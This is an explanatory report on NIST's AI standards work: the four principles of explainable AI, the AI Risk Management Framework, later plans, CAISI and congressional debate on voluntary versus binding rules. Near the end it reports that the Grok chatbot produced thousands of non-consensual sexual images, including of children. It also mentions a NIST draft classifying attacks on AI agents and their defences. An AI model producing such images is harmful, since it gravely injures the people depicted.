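### Four principles of explainable AI

NIST was much further from measuring explainability. In January 2020, Copan told the Senate that a draft on the subject would come out later that month. In March, his written testimony to the House, *Reauthorization of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020), no longer gave a date. The draft, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in August. P. Jonathon Phillips, a NIST researcher who had worked on face recognition for many years, led the team that wrote it.

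The hypothetical benefits agency from the discussion of the 2019 plan, which wants software to flag urgent disability claims, can illustrate all four principles.

1. **Explanation:** The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs. The software marks a claim as urgent and cites the claimant's recent stay in hospital. This principle does not require the reason to be clear or even correct.
2. **Meaningful:** The user can understand the explanation. A claimant might need one plain sentence, while an engineer looking for a fault might need the weight of every factor.
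3. **Explanation accuracy:** The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. If the software really ranked the claim by postcode, citing the hospital stay breaks this principle, even if the claim was in fact urgent.
4. **Knowledge limits:** The system recognises cases that it cannot handle. If a claim involves a rare disease that was absent from the training data, the software passes it to a member of staff. The draft's own example was a program that identifies birds: given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird.

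The second and third principles can conflict. A full account of a large model's calculations would be accurate but useless to most claimants, and a sentence they could follow would leave out almost everything. The team acknowledged this and concluded that different audiences need different explanations. It also compared AI with people, who often give sincere but wrong accounts of why they made a decision. The comparison is a fair warning against expecting perfection from software, but a weak excuse for inaccurate explanations, because an agency can examine a program's workings and rerun the same claim with one detail changed, which it cannot do with an official's memory.

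The draft called for reasons for "all outputs", which would be a heavy demand on a system that makes thousands of trivial decisions an hour. Its wording on knowledge limits was too loose, since AI systems can be confident and wrong. It allowed a system to operate under the conditions it was designed for "or" when it was sufficiently confident in its output, which, read literally, let a confident system work far outside its intended use.

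NIST took public comments until October 2020, held a workshop in January 2021 and published the final version that September, after Copan had left. The team dropped the word "all" and allowed explanations to cover a system's process as well as its outputs. It also changed "or" to "and", so a system should meet both conditions before it operates. It replaced the draft's five categories of explanation, such as those for regulators and developers, with a more flexible description of an explanation's purpose and style.

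Even the final version set no pass mark. An agency could use it to ask a supplier better questions, but not to measure how much better one product's explanations were than another's. NIST could measure the difference between two groups or two algorithms in face recognition, but for explainability it had only agreed on what it wanted to measure.

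## How far did this work lead to the AI Risk Management Framework?

NIST wrote the framework because Congress ordered it to, and the 2019 plan was one of several sources. NIST published it on 26 January 2023, two years after Copan left. A law and NIST's own statements document some of the links between the framework and his years as director, while the rest are inferred from timing and resemblance.

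### The links, one by one

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists the plan as one of its three origins, alongside the National AI Initiative Act and the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. The plan's part was limited, though, because it recommended federal research on how to manage AI's risks rather than a guide for companies and agencies to follow.

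Copan's personal influence on the AI Risk Management Framework can only be weakly inferred. At the April 2019 hearing, Representative Roger Marshall asked him about the Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide to handling personal data that NIST was then drafting. The transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology shows that Copan saw frameworks as an alternative to regulation. He said companies had asked for this one because they faced a "patchwork of regulations" at home and abroad. He wanted it to reflect best practices, without the "checkbox" mindset he associated with regulation. A framework is meant to keep companies reviewing their risks, since a company can pass an inspection and still miss a new threat.

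Copan's remarks were about privacy and cybersecurity. Senator Blunt later raised the idea of a framework for AI, which Copan thought might be premature. NIST did follow the model that Copan admired. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her 2023 testimony to the House, Tabassi likened the AI framework to the Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks. But that model was already in regular use before Copan's remarks.

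The order from Congress is the best-documented link. The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, after Congress overrode a veto by Trump that was unrelated to AI. The act directed NIST to work with companies and other agencies on a voluntary framework of standards, guidelines and methods for developing and assessing trustworthy AI and reducing its risks. Congress ordered this without waiting for the measurements that Copan had wanted first.

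At a hearing in September 2022, Haley Stevens, who had also chaired Copan's budget hearing, said that "we also directed NIST" to develop the framework. Randy Feenstra, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, described its origin the same way. Neither mentioned the 2019 plan in the opening statements printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). House appropriators had praised the plan in a report on that winter's spending bill, so some members knew of it, but this does not show it influenced the Act.

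Elham Tabassi worked on both the plan and the framework. She co-wrote the plan with three others, became the federal coordinator for AI standards, and by 2023 led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI. Her team started on the framework in July 2021 and took 18 months, about three times as long as NIST had for the plan. The team held three large workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

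NIST would probably have had to write a framework even without the plan. The plan more likely helped by giving Tabassi's team experience with the subject, industry contacts and part of a vocabulary.

### How the framework works

NIST built the practical half of the framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each breaks down into categories and subcategories, which describe results to aim for.

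The hypothetical agency that wants software to flag urgent disability claims would govern by deciding who answers for the software and who can switch it off. Staff would map by writing down what the software is for, whom it affects and how it might fail, perhaps by overlooking people with no recent hospital records. They would measure by running it on old claims and counting the urgent ones it misses. If it missed 4 percent overall but 15 percent among people without recent hospital records, the agency could manage the risk by sending claims from that group straight to staff, making the supplier fix the fault or cancelling the purchase.

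The Govern function continues throughout, while the other three apply to a particular system at a particular stage. Staff would also need to repeat the measurements after launch because the incoming claims will change.

The agency still has to judge whether 15 percent is too high, because the framework does not settle this. Tabassi told Congress that accuracy figures alone are not enough to decide whether to use a system, since people should tolerate fewer errors as the possible harm grows. Mapping partly meets the complaint that the 2019 plan left decisions about risk to owners and users, because it includes claimants' interests in the analysis, though claimants still have no vote on the decision.

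NIST also published a playbook of suggested actions and has begun writing profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology or sector. The first, published in July 2024, covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. About 1,000 people had joined the working group that helped prepare it.

### What changed in the definition of trustworthy AI

The framework kept most of the properties in the 2019 plan and added several.

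| 2019 plan | 2023 framework | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability | Valid and reliable | Reliability kept; accuracy now part of validity |
| Safety | Safe | Kept |
| Security, resiliency | Secure and resilient | Kept |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability added |
| Accountability (in a box only) | Accountable and transparent | Transparency added |
| Objectivity | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Probably renamed and widened |
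| None | Privacy-enhanced | Added |

Congress is the most likely source of the additions. The Act, as NIST quoted it in its March 2022 report to Congress, required common definitions for a list of properties that included transparency, interpretability, privacy, fairness and bias. The plan included reliability, resilience and accountability, which were not on the Act's list. The framework's list therefore appears to combine the two. NIST has not described it that way, and the same terms could have come from other sources. Copan had already put privacy on his list in January 2020, and three outside groups had asked for fairness in 2019.

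NIST also drew on international standards work, adapting its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, a terminology standard from SC 42. The standard was still in development in 2019 but was ready for NIST to use by 2022.

### What became of the four recommendations

NIST's report to Congress gives a mixed picture of the plan's first two and a half years. To improve coordination, the government had created Tabassi's post and, in April 2021, added a working group of agencies. When Tabassi then surveyed agencies about their needs, nearly all said that AI mattered to their work. Yet their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal", and some said they lacked the resources to do more. This was the plan's most important shortfall, because its central request had been for deeper, long-term engagement.

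The career path for standards staff did not yet exist either. Several agencies were reviewing options, and NIST was working with the Office of Personnel Management on a job classification for AI.

Research went better, mainly because NIST could do much of it itself. It started projects on bias, security, explainability and evaluation, and wrote reports, including one on how to assess users' trust in AI. The partnerships described in the report are harder to credit to the plan. Much of the evidence for them concerns grants from the National Science Foundation, including a programme on fairness run jointly with Amazon. The foundation launched its AI research institutes in October 2019, two months after the plan, so it had probably started preparing them before the plan came out.

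NIST cited U.S. membership in the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts, and talks with Britain as examples of international work. It also cited the OECD's AI principles, but these came before the plan, so they cannot be a result of it.

A second plan followed in July 2024, this time under an executive order from President Joe Biden. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) expanded on the priorities of 2019 and took principles from the framework. It addressed companies, universities and civil society as well as federal agencies, and sorted topics by how ready they were for standards:

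- **Urgent and ready:** terminology, testing methods (including tests for bias), risk management, security, privacy and the origins of digital content.
- **Needed, but requiring more scientific work:** the energy use of AI models, data sets for testing, and ways to check that a product meets a standard.
- **Needed, but requiring basic research:** explainability, and how people and AI systems can make good decisions together.

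This was more useful than the 2019 table, which had marked existing standards for other technologies as "Available". It also shows that progress was uneven. Risk management had been a research topic, but committees could now standardise it, with the framework as a starting point. Explainability still needed basic research three years after NIST finished its four principles. The new plan repeated the request that agencies take part in standards work and find staff and money for it, which suggests that the weakness seen in the survey had persisted.

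NIST had to report to the president on progress within 180 days. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, at about the time the report was due.

### Revision and new work since 2025

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Michael Kratsios, who had presented the 2019 plan to the Senate as a White House official, defended the request at a House hearing in January 2026. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, he said that "inserting political rhetoric" into NIST's work devalued it. He wanted NIST to concentrate on the science of measurement. He gave no example in his answer of a passage that had damaged NIST's technical work.

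The Act requires NIST to define fairness and bias as aspects of trustworthiness, so NIST could cut particular references to them in the revision but would find it hard to drop the subject. In August 2026, more than a year after the request, NIST was still working on the new version.

Much of the political attention has moved to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST that evaluates advanced AI models. NIST set it up under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its work includes assessing the national security implications of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such evaluations are closer to NIST's face recognition tests than to the framework, because they examine particular products, while the framework guides the organisations that build or use them.

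CAISI has no permanent basis in law. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to give it one and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

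Other bills that the committee approved that day would have the Commerce Department, through NIST:

- write voluntary guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI;
- test voluntary ways of documenting AI models;
- run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems;
- support research and standards on the origin of digital content.

These bills would extend the 2019 approach. Obernolte was also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would add safety provisions for the most advanced models and override many state AI laws.

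Funding remains a problem, as it was under Copan. Stevens said at the January hearing that the 2026 budget cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programmes. Kratsios said in answer to a later question that the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI steady. The 2020 budget request had also favoured AI while proposing to shrink the agency.

NIST has nevertheless started several projects that continue earlier work. In December 2025 it released a draft profile that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, the National Law Review reported. A concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure followed in April 2026, according to NIST's official *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a programme that will grade AI models on exclusive data. Its first phase covers quantum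 science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). The 2019 plan had recommended testbeds and benchmarks of this general kind.

Security is the clearest link between NIST's later AI work and Copan's years there. In January 2020 he told the Senate about a draft glossary of attacks on machine learning. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft report on the same subject, focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It classifies attacks, describes defences and is open for comment until 18 December. The report is meant to inform later standards but is not a standard itself.

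In June, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It fits the framework's advice to keep managing risk after launch, and it gives buyers a reason to distrust any security standard that a system has to pass only once.

The November draft uses "SI" because Trump signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Agencies have applied it unevenly, Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The change is awkward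 for NIST, which treats shared terminology as a foundation for standards, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

### Are voluntary standards enough?

Copan thought voluntary frameworks could manage risk better than regulation, at least for privacy and cybersecurity. Kratsios made a related argument about AI in 2026 and, like Copan, used the word "patchwork". He said 50 sets of state rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over new ones. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, wanted Congress to promote independent evaluations of models and "consensus-based standards".

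The argument is strongest where the technology changes quickly or nobody knows how to measure a property. A law requiring explainability in 2020 would have had no reliable test for it. NIST can also revise a framework without waiting for Congress, but that also lets a new administration ask for political changes.

There is little evidence that voluntary guidance works. Tabassi said that organisations in the United States and abroad were adopting the framework and had received it "exceptionally" well. She was speaking for the agency that wrote the framework, and adoption does not show that an organisation's systems became safer.

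Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted binding rules to remain available. At the January hearing she said states should be free to protect their citizens as long as Congress passed nothing, though she thought some of California's proposals had gone too far. Her main example was Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had produced thousands of sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. She said Musk had acted only under public pressure, and then by restricting the image feature to paying users.

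The Grok case shows the limits of any voluntary guide, although Lofgren was not discussing NIST's framework. The framework had been available for three years, and xAI could ignore it without legal penalty. Laws did not prevent the images either, so the case also shows that a binding rule needs enforcement. Even Kratsios, who opposes broad AI regulation, relied on a statute for this harm. When Lofgren pressed him, he cited the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, as proof that the administration would impose guardrails.

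Voluntary standards work best when the organisation that follows them also suffers if the system fails. A bank, for example, has its own reasons to stop fraud. But the people in Grok's images were not xAI's customers, and a disability claimant cannot take a claim to another agency. CSET had raised a similar worry about the 2019 plan. In cases like these, a law, regulation or contract has to make at least part of the standard compulsory.

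NIST would still have plenty to do. Obernolte described CAISI's evaluations as a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that already oversee particular industries, so that each would not have to invent its own tests. To limit how many urgent claims the benefits software may miss, a regulator would need an agreed way to count the missed claims.
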